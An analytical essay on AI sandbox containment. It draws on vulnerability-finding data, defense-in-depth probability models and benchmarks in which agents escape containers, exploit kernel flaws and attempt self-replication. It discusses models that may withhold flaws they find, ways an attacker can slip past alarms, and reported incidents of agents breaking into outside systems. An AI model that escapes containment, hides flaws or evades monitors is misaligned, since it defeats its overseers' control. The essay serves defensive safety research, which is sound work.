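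The backlog grew over the summer and autumn. By November 2, Anthropic's public count listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. The count also listed 629 repairs, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) disputes that figure, having found only 217 in the ledger where Anthropic records what became of each flaw. Since September, Anthropic's total of findings had grown by nearly 12,000, while the ledger had gained only 15 repairs. About four-fifths of the findings are still secret, so the ledger may show fewer repairs partly because Anthropic counts some that it hasn't yet revealed.

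The quality of the reports is also in doubt. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. In September, VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the data and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. These are fair reasons to discount the totals, but even Garrity considers AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws.

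In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but these delays show that a known flaw can remain dangerous long afterward. Someone building a sandbox is still in a better position than most defenders. A builder who learns of a flaw in open-source software can repair their own copy without waiting for the maintainers, or turn off the feature that contains it. If neither is possible, they can postpone running the agent, whereas a bank can't close for two months while it waits for a patch.

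### Testing a barrier with the model it will hold

Developers who worry that an AI will find flaws they missed can have the AI look for those flaws first. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Anthropic published it in August, after its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. The company has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. It now also has unreleased models try to escape from its virtualization software, so that engineers can repair any flaws the models find.

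Anthropic asks outside organizations to have an unreleased model try to escape its sandbox before they test it with reduced safeguards. The model first studies how the sandbox is set up and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the machines have no internet access, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. Trail of Bits, an outside firm, ran a similar exercise with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber that turned up three zero-days, which suggests that the method works.

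Anthropic also searched the records of its own recent evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach something forbidden. It found misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. A careful builder could have caught these misconfigurations without help from a leading model.

The method takes advantage of the overlap that Paddy and Brian lacked. If the tester found the same flaws that the contained model would find, and the builder fixed them all, the model would have nothing left to use. In practice the overlap is partial, because language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model may explore different parts of the barrier.

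The builder therefore needs many test runs. Suppose the model has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping on any run. A hundred test runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no escape. Yet if the model then did 5,000 runs of real work, at least one escape would be almost certain. Anthropic advises its partners to test at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

After n test runs without an escape, a builder can be 95% confident only that the chance of escape per run is below about 3/n. To be that confident that 5,000 working runs carry less than a 1% risk of any escape, the builder would need 1.5 million clean tests. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect. A model in a test is trying to get out, while a model at work usually has no reason to, so a test run should reveal more about the risk of escape than a working run would.

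A more serious objection is that a model that wanted to escape later could report minor flaws and withhold the most useful one. The builder can check a reported flaw by trying it out, but has no similar test for a report that there are no more. Anthropic's models have reported flaws in Firecracker and runc, but nobody can be certain that they reported everything they noticed.

Erasing the model's memory after the test helps only a little, because if the model found the flaw once, a later copy could well find it again. A builder could plant flaws, as DARPA did, and see whether the model reports them. That would expose a model that hides flaws indiscriminately, but a clever one might recognize the planted flaws and report only those.

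A builder would be harder to deceive if they also used a similarly skilled model from another company, which may report flaws that the first model withholds. Suppose the first model reports 20 flaws and the second reports 25, with ten in common. The second has found half of the flaws the first reported, so if the two search independently, it has probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 50, and since the builder knows of 35, about 15 remain unreported. This estimate will be too low if the models tend to miss the same flaws, and the check fails if both have the same reason to withhold what they find.

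The builder of a small barrier can avoid the problem by asking the model for a machine-checked proof that the barrier doesn't have a certain kind of flaw, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

### Search effort or general ability

Brian had more of everything than Paddy and still lost, so even a defender with greater general ability can fail to protect a large enough barrier. A modest team can protect a small barrier if it finds every flaw. The outcome depends mostly on how much of the barrier the defender has searched and how skillfully. An AI's general ability threatens the barrier only if it makes the AI better at finding flaws in it.

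A defender with a weaker model can't always make up for it by searching longer. Anthropic's May update reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The browser versions differ, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the better model. Still, it would be rash for a builder to assume that a newer model will find no flaws because an older one found none.

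The builder doesn't need to be skilled at finding flaws, because a model can do that. People still have to judge the model's reports, make the repairs and delay the agent's work until they have finished, which takes patience and money more than brilliance. The claim that the builder must match the AI's capability is strongest when the barrier is too large to prove correct or search completely, and the AI inside it finds flaws better than any tool the builder can trust.

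## What adding layers of defense achieves

A builder who can't prove a layer of defense correct or find all its flaws can add more layers behind it. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and an attempt to escape has a 1% chance of getting past each. If the layers fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance of getting past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. On these assumptions, a builder could make up for mediocre layers by adding more, without having to match any of the AI's capabilities.

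Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator's password. Each layer still fails 1% of the time, but the shared cause alone defeats all three with a probability of 5% of 1%, or 5 in 10,000. That is about 500 times the earlier figure.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
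|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

Even when layers share some causes of failure, a second layer cuts the risk by a factor of 17. A third adds little and a fourth almost nothing. By then the builder would gain more from removing shared causes, since halving the share of failures they cause, from 5% to 2.5%, would halve the total risk.

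### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from software for aircraft and other dangerous machines. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

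In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers required each program to pass 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

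Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Given their individual failure rates, two or more should have failed on about 126 of the cases. That happened on 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

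Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't fully explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment used a casual programming process, too little testing and too small a problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also found no sign that the study that supposedly contradicted theirs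 had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average 70 times in 100,000, while a group of three that voted failed 4 times in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been roughly one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001) and found clear evidence that using different versions makes software more reliable, but no agreement about how much.

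### Why separate work fails together

People can make the same mistakes without copying each other if some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this into a model. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

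P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability of them failing together would be the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same applies to barriers. Suppose 2% of possible attacks are hard to stop and get past any given layer half the time, while the rest never succeed. Each layer then fails 1% of the time, as before. But all three fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.5³, or 25 in 10,000, even though the layers share no password, code or builder.

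A capable attacker makes this worse. Knight and Leveson's radar data were random, but an attacker who can recognize the attacks that are hard to stop will try only those, and then has a one in eight chance of getting past all three layers. Failure rates measured on random or clumsy attacks are therefore a poor guide to how well the layers will stop a skilled attacker.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different methods. They replaced the variance with a covariance, which measures how much the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. In the barrier example, if the 2% of attacks that can pass one layer are all different from the 2% that can pass another, no attack gets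 through both. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance probably isn't negative in practice, but Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case.

Layers of defense seem to add more protection when they have different weaknesses. Choosing such layers takes knowledge of what each one depends on more than exceptional ability. In Vercel's sandbox, for example, the virtual machine and the firewall both relied on the host's kernel. An attacker with full control of the host, which the PwnEscape team achieved in a lab, could bypass both. A firewall on a separate machine would still have been an obstacle.

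Confirming that layers are independent is much harder than making them more independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Confirming with 95% confidence that three layers fail together less than once in a million attempts would take about three million tests without such a failure.

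### When AI writes the versions

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI has made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the entry tests.

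Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same cases.

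Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the benefit of combining programs of similar quality may be smaller than the drop from 387 to 131.

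A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used 224 programming problems and 12 models, many of them small or old by late-2026 standards. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when one model wrote all three. Asking for unconventional solutions made little difference, while using different models helped somewhat. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which are the kind an attacker would try.

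These experiments measured voting on ordinary tasks, so their percentages don't apply directly to sandboxes. They still give a builder good reason not to treat two barriers as independent just because an AI wrote them in separate sessions.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants have duplicate pumps, valves and generators in case one fails, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has data on their common-cause failures going back to 1980. The table below gives the share of failures that disabled every component in a group. The oldest figures come from *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021), and the others from *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022).

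| Period of the data | Both components of a pair | All components of a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 1991–2005 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| 1997–2015 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The assumption that 5% of failures are shared is therefore realistic for older pairs of components but too high for recent groups of three. The table counts a failure of all three components once, but each component has failed, so about 1.4% of any one component's failures in the latest data were shared by all three. Three layers that behaved like this would all fail together about 1.4 times in 10,000, which is still about 140 times the rate for independent layers.

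Part of the decline for groups of three may come from a change of method in 2003, when analysts replaced an assumption about larger groups that they had found too pessimistic. But *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that common-cause failures of all kinds also fell, from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Environmental causes, such as heat or debris, are two to three times as likely as the average cause to disable a whole group. Strainers, which filter debris out of water, have similarly high rates.

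The nuclear rates are probably too low for a sandbox holding a capable agent that is trying to escape, because the agent can look for whatever the layers have in common, whereas debris clogs strainers by accident.

A sandbox builder may learn more from how nuclear engineers treat digital controls than from the rates. When a digital controller fails, it can disable several pieces of equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues recommend including each such dependency explicitly in the plant model instead of estimating a general rate. A firm could do the same for its billing agent by listing every account, machine and program that can switch off more than one layer.

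### Many attempts

An AI agent may get thousands of chances to escape, and how quickly the risk adds up depends on where the uncertainty lies. In the earlier example, the chance of getting past three layers was 5 in 10,000. If attempts succeed or fail independently, for instance because success depends on lucky timing, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, or about 39% after 1,000 attempts.

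But it may be uncertain whether a usable flaw exists at all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one does, and that if so, the agent has a 1% chance of finding it on each attempt. The chance of escape on the first attempt is again 5 in 10,000. After n attempts it is 0.05 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which never exceeds 5%.

| Attempts | Chance of escape if each attempt is a separate gamble | Chance of escape if a flaw may or may not exist |
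|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 5.0% |

A more capable agent might find the flaw on half of its attempts. Its chance of escaping on the first attempt would rise to 2.5%, but its chance of ever escaping would still be 5%, because there is a 95% chance that no flaw exists. This holds only if the 5% includes flaws that today's testers could not find.

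A sandbox that relies on millions of lines of code almost certainly has a flaw, so whether an attacker escapes depends on its skill and persistence. GPT 5.6-Cyber needed both skill and persistence to escape from the virtual machine that Trail of Bits' engineer had rebuilt. A small barrier whose proof is sound is very unlikely to have a flaw, so greater skill makes little difference.

Real sandboxes combine both kinds of uncertainty. A thousand attempts on one unchanging sandbox mostly test whether it has a flaw. A thousand sandboxes set up by hand are more like independent trials, because staff could make a new mistake in each one. Sandboxes built from one template share its mistakes, and every software update may add a new flaw.

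The same distinction determines how reassuring a clean record is. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, the next attempt is as dangerous as the first. If success depends instead on whether a flaw exists, 1,000 genuine but failed attempts by the weaker agent would cut the chance of a flaw from 5% to about two in a million. That reduction would apply only to flaws that this agent could have found.

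### The chance of noticing

Layers also give people more opportunities to notice an attack. Suppose an escape requires 40 steps, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that leads somebody to stop the agent in time. The chance that an attempt finishes without raising such an alarm is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so alarms that each usually fail can together stop most attempts.

Skilled attackers can do much better. One who needs only ten steps has a 60% chance of finishing unnoticed. One who still needs 40 steps but cuts the chance of an alarm to 1% per step has a 67% chance. Practising on a private copy of the software would let an attacker make its mistakes without setting off alarms.

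The alarms can also all fail for the same reason, most obviously because nobody acts on them. If there is a 20% chance that staff are ignoring alarms altogether, the share of 40-step attempts that succeed unnoticed rises from 13% to 30%. False alarms often give staff a reason to ignore them. If ordinary work sets off a false alarm once in every 1,000 steps, 10,000 harmless runs of 40 steps each will produce about 400 false alarms.

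Response speed also matters, because an alarm on the last step usually comes too late. If people take an hour to respond and the agent finishes all 40 steps in ten minutes, even perfect alarms achieve nothing unless they stop the agent automatically. Limits on outgoing data give people more time to respond by slowing the theft of a model's weights.

Detection is especially valuable against repeated attempts. Suppose each escape attempt independently has a 5 in 10,000 chance of success, and the operator notices only one in 20 failed attempts but stops running the model once it notices one. The model then has about a 1% chance of escaping before it is caught, compared with 39% if it could make 1,000 attempts without being stopped. Some failed attempts are easy to notice because they crash the machine, but the operator has to investigate the crash rather than just restart the machine.

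### Layered safeguards for AI

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, found in its *Second Key Update* (2025) that AI developers were adopting layered safeguards, or defense in depth. It concluded that combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring strengthens overall protection.

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a "Swiss cheese" diagram in the full report, which was published in February 2026. Each layer of defense in the diagram is a slice with holes, which the other slices cover. A common-cause failure is a hole that runs through every slice. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests and also filter its inputs and outputs. If the filters come from a similar model, they may well miss the same cleverly worded requests that the main model fails to refuse. AI laboratories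 have also acknowledged problems with single or linked layers in their own test environments.

Technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, according to *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Another summary, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, notes that tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use. A developer who measures a 1% failure rate in testing may therefore see a higher rate after release, even before accounting for failures that share a cause.

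The report also calls for protection outside the AI companies, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures don't keep an AI in its sandbox, but they are less likely to fail for the same reasons as the developer's own layers. For example, a power company that keeps its control systems off the internet stays protected from an escaped agent even if the developer misconfigured every sandbox.

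## Controlled tests of AI agents trying to get out

To learn whether an attacker's capability matters, researchers need to test agents of different ability against the same barrier. Several experiments have done this. Most used barriers with flaws the researchers already knew about, so their results are better evidence of how well agents exploit flaws than of whether agents can get past a sound barrier.

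### Containers with a planted weakness

SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 tasks from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In each task, Marchand and colleagues put an agent in a software container with a deliberate weakness. They put a short secret text in a file outside the container, and the agent succeeds if it submits exactly that text. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach real systems.

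Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers at once. Eight are in the software that runs containers or in its settings, such as settings that give a container far more permissions than it needs. The other six involve the kernel that the container shares with its host. All 18 are publicly documented.

The agent can run any command, usually with administrator rights inside the container, but has no search tool. It is told that it is in a container and that its job is to get out, but not what the weakness is. Nobody monitors it, so it doesn't need to hide what it does.

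A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional who knew about container escapes would need. Two other experts rated them independently and mostly agreed to within one level. Each model made five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens each time.

The best models in the first round were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

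| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Runs in which Opus 4.5 escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5 also escaped in 40% of its runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Marchand and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 90 runs overall (49%), which is only possible if it succeeded every time on the two easiest levels. Elsewhere they give its success rate as 56% without explaining the difference. The 56% may be the share of tasks it solved at least once, since 10 of 18 is 56%.

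Many of the runs cost only about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern is an average over many different weaknesses. On some tasks, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, as though the escape took a fixed amount of work. On others, short and long runs both succeeded, so an attacker might do better with many short attempts than with one long one. An operator can reduce the risk of escape by limiting an agent's budget, but failure on a small budget is poor evidence that the sandbox has no flaw.

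In another version of the test, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. The hint helped both models a great deal when they could use fewer than 100,000 tokens. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Opus 4.5 could apparently exploit some weaknesses that it could not find unaided. A scanner that checks for known flaws could help an agent in much the same way as the hint.

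During development, models also escaped in four unplanned ways. Two used default login details that the developers had left in place when they set up the virtual machine. In the other two, the model ignored the planted kernel flaw and used an easier one in the same outdated kernel. The developers closed all four routes before the main tests. AISI's summary of the project, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, treats such a case as a sign of how easily gaps appear in container setups, even when security-conscious teams design them. The login details are a good example, because changing a default password requires no unusual ability, yet professional researchers of container escapes forgot to do it.

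### Newer models and crashed sandboxes

Marchand and colleagues soon updated their results, because models released within two months of the first version did much better. They gave the new models up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5.

Many of the remaining failures happened because the agent broke its own sandbox. Some attacks crashed the container or the whole virtual machine, and the agent could then do nothing more:

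| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox had crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview therefore escaped in 76 of its 90 runs, and the other 14 ended in a crash. The update compares Opus 4.5's 56% with Mythos Preview's 100%, but the second figure counts tasks solved at least once in five attempts. The share of successful runs rose from 49% to 84%. The larger budget may explain some of that rise but not all of it, because the other three models in the table had the same budget and failed at least twice as often as Mythos Preview.

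Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That holds only if somebody investigates the crash. If the sandbox just restarts, Mythos Preview would probably not need many more attempts to escape.

### A test without sound barriers

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a known way out. The benchmark has no containers with correct settings and up-to-date software, and it leaves out zero-days, hypervisor escapes and attempts to persuade people. It also has no defenders who might notice an attack. Mythos Preview's perfect score shows that the model can find and use almost any well-known hole in a container, but it could be much worse at escaping from a container that has none.

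The virtual machine around each container was meant to be secure, but the tests didn't measure whether agents could escape it. The flag was in the virtual machine's own file system, so an agent that had read it had finished its task and had no reason to go further.

A useful further test would be to run the same agents in the same containers with the weaknesses removed. Any escape would then point to a zero-day or a mistake the researchers had missed. If no agent escaped, the result would be harder to interpret, because 90 failures in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of escape is below about 3% per run. AISI has a private set of tasks, but the published results don't cover it.

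The benchmark only weakly supports the claim that the builder must match the AI's capability, because a careful builder could have removed every planted weakness by installing updates and checking settings. Models can also help the builder do this. AISI reported in July 2026 that its engineers had used leading models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

### Attacker skill once a flaw exists

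In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, large models escaped far more often than small ones. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family as Opus, and 16% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

On the most obvious misconfigurations, the smaller models often did about as well as the large ones. They fell far behind when they had to adapt an attack, compile it or carry out several steps in the right order. Whether the attacker's capability matters therefore depends on the flaw. A weak attacker can escape a container that gives it control of the host as easily as a strong attacker can, but exploiting an old kernel flaw still takes some skill.

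Part of the gap came from differences in persistence. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of its runs. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped before its budget ran out, often after writing that the task was impossible or that it needed authorization. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of what it could do if it kept trying. Haiku 4.5 never gave up early, so its low score probably reflects a lack of skill.

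A builder who can't rule out a leftover flaw is therefore safer with a weak agent than with a strong one. But that protection disappears when a better model replaces the weak one, even though the barrier hasn't changed. Opus 4.5 never solved a task at level 4 or 5, and Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5's release, solved them all.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

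An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to exploit it. The flaw might only crash a program, and the attacker has to turn that crash into control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tests this skill. Its academic designers worked with staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to produce an attack that runs code with rights it shouldn't have, which it proves by retrieving a flag. An AI judge checks whether the attack used the flaw the agent was given. In a sample of 58 attacks, one of the two judging systems agreed with human experts on all 58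 and the other on 56.

The kernel tasks come closest to testing containment. The agent's attack runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine. It has to take control of the virtual machine's kernel to break out of the sandbox and reach the flag, but it doesn't have to escape the virtual machine.

Wang and colleagues ran every task with standard defenses switched off. They then repeated each successful attack task with the defenses on. Most of these defenses are simple mechanisms. For example, one places code and data at random positions in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where they are. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited:

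| Model | Defenses off | Defenses on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

This is some of the best available evidence for the weaker form of the matching claim, that containment becomes more likely to fail as the attacker becomes more capable. The strongest models exploited more flaws and lost a smaller share of their successes when the defenses were turned on. The defenses stopped all 38 successes of the four weakest models. About seven would have remained if they had survived at the 19% average rate for all the models.

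The same table is evidence against the strict form of the claim. Memory randomization and a few similar mechanisms, which have no intelligence, defeated most of what Mythos Preview could do, even though every task began with a real flaw that the agent had been told about. These defenses were useful without matching the model's capability, but they had to be switched on, and many builders would find a 29% survival rate much too high.

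Of the 193 kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and Mythos Preview on 12, and no other model succeeded on more than one. With the defenses on, GPT-5.5 still succeeded on eight of those 22 and Mythos Preview on three of its 12. Some of the 193 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

More time helped only the stronger of two models. When given six hours per task instead of two, Opus 4.6 still achieved nearly all of its 15 successes in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview continued to achieve new ones after two hours. Limiting an agent's running time therefore does more to contain a strong model than a weak one, and working longer doesn't necessarily make up for a weak model's lack of skill.

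The agents also found flaws other than the ones they had been given. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended flaw for 120. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. In a few cases it decided the original flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one. Many of these programs were old versions, so the agents may have already known some of the other flaws. A builder who fixes only the listed flaws could still leave more useful ones nearby.

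Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%, although the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI had also found that all three of its GPT-5.6 models scored higher on ExploitGym with more reasoning.

A test stops distinguishing between models once they reach the top of its scale. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that many earlier benchmarks obscured Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in writing attacks because both models scored close to the maximum. ExploitGym made the difference visible. SandboxEscapeBench now has the same problem as those earlier benchmarks, with little room to show that a newer model is better at escaping than Mythos Preview.

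METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on ExploitGym.

### Tests on current software

A few tests have used systems without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require the agent to break into current, commonly used systems. Success rates were low. GPT-5.5 had already identified the most serious flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and the newer model cost about the same or slightly more per success. These results concern software in general, so they don't show how often an agent would escape from any particular sandbox.

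Research on Linux is more directly relevant to containers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automatic system that searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let a program gain more rights than it should have. In one run costing $1.2 million, the system confirmed 948 of these flaws and wrote repairs. That is about $1,270 per flaw, whereas Google offered $50,337 in 2021 for a single attack using a new flaw of this kind.

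A fully updated container may therefore still depend on a kernel with hundreds of unreported flaws. Containers block some of the requests that kernel attacks need, so only some of the 948 flaws would be useful for an escape, but an escape needs only one, or a few in combination. SandboxEscapeBench excludes zero-days to keep its set of tasks fixed, and this research suggests that the exclusion matters a good deal for containers that share the host's kernel. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more of these flaws, which supports the builder reading for a barrier as large as Linux.

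Anthropic tested whether an early version of Mythos Preview could escape from a secured computer that was meant to reach only a few chosen services. A simulated user told the model to escape and find a way to send a message to the researcher running the test. The model devised a multi-step attack, gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. This was closer to a test of a secure barrier than anything in SandboxEscapeBench. But a single success doesn't show how often the model would escape, and without knowing what was wrong with the network limit, it is hard to say whether preventing the escape would have taken a more capable builder or only a more careful one.

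Developers' ratings of their models can't settle this either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having High capability in cybersecurity, but that rating describes their skills and would be the same whatever sandbox they ran in. Trail of Bits' experiment, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a rebuilt QEMU virtual machine but not from Firecracker, is more useful here.

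An agent inside a sandbox can also learn things that the sandbox's builder meant to hide. In April 2026, AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Chalmers had argued that a leakproof simulation must keep information from getting in as well as out. Ordinary companies' sandboxes probably reveal more than a specialist institute's.

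### What an agent could do after an escape

To get away permanently, an AI model would have to do more than escape its sandbox. An agent usually runs code on a different machine from the one that stores the model's weights, so the model would also have to obtain the weights, find other computers to run on, copy itself there and avoid being shut down.

AISI's benchmark RepliBench tests simplified versions of these steps. In one task the agent must buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it must pass the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

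The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing, so its chance of doing so would be lower than its average score. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four 13% of the time. Real services would also be harder than AISI's simplified versions, and AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

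Those results are more than a year old, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. RepliBench also measures a model's skills, not the strength of a barrier, so it is more relevant to how bad an escape would be than to how likely one is. A model could score 100% at buying computing power and still fail to get its own weights past a limit on outgoing data.

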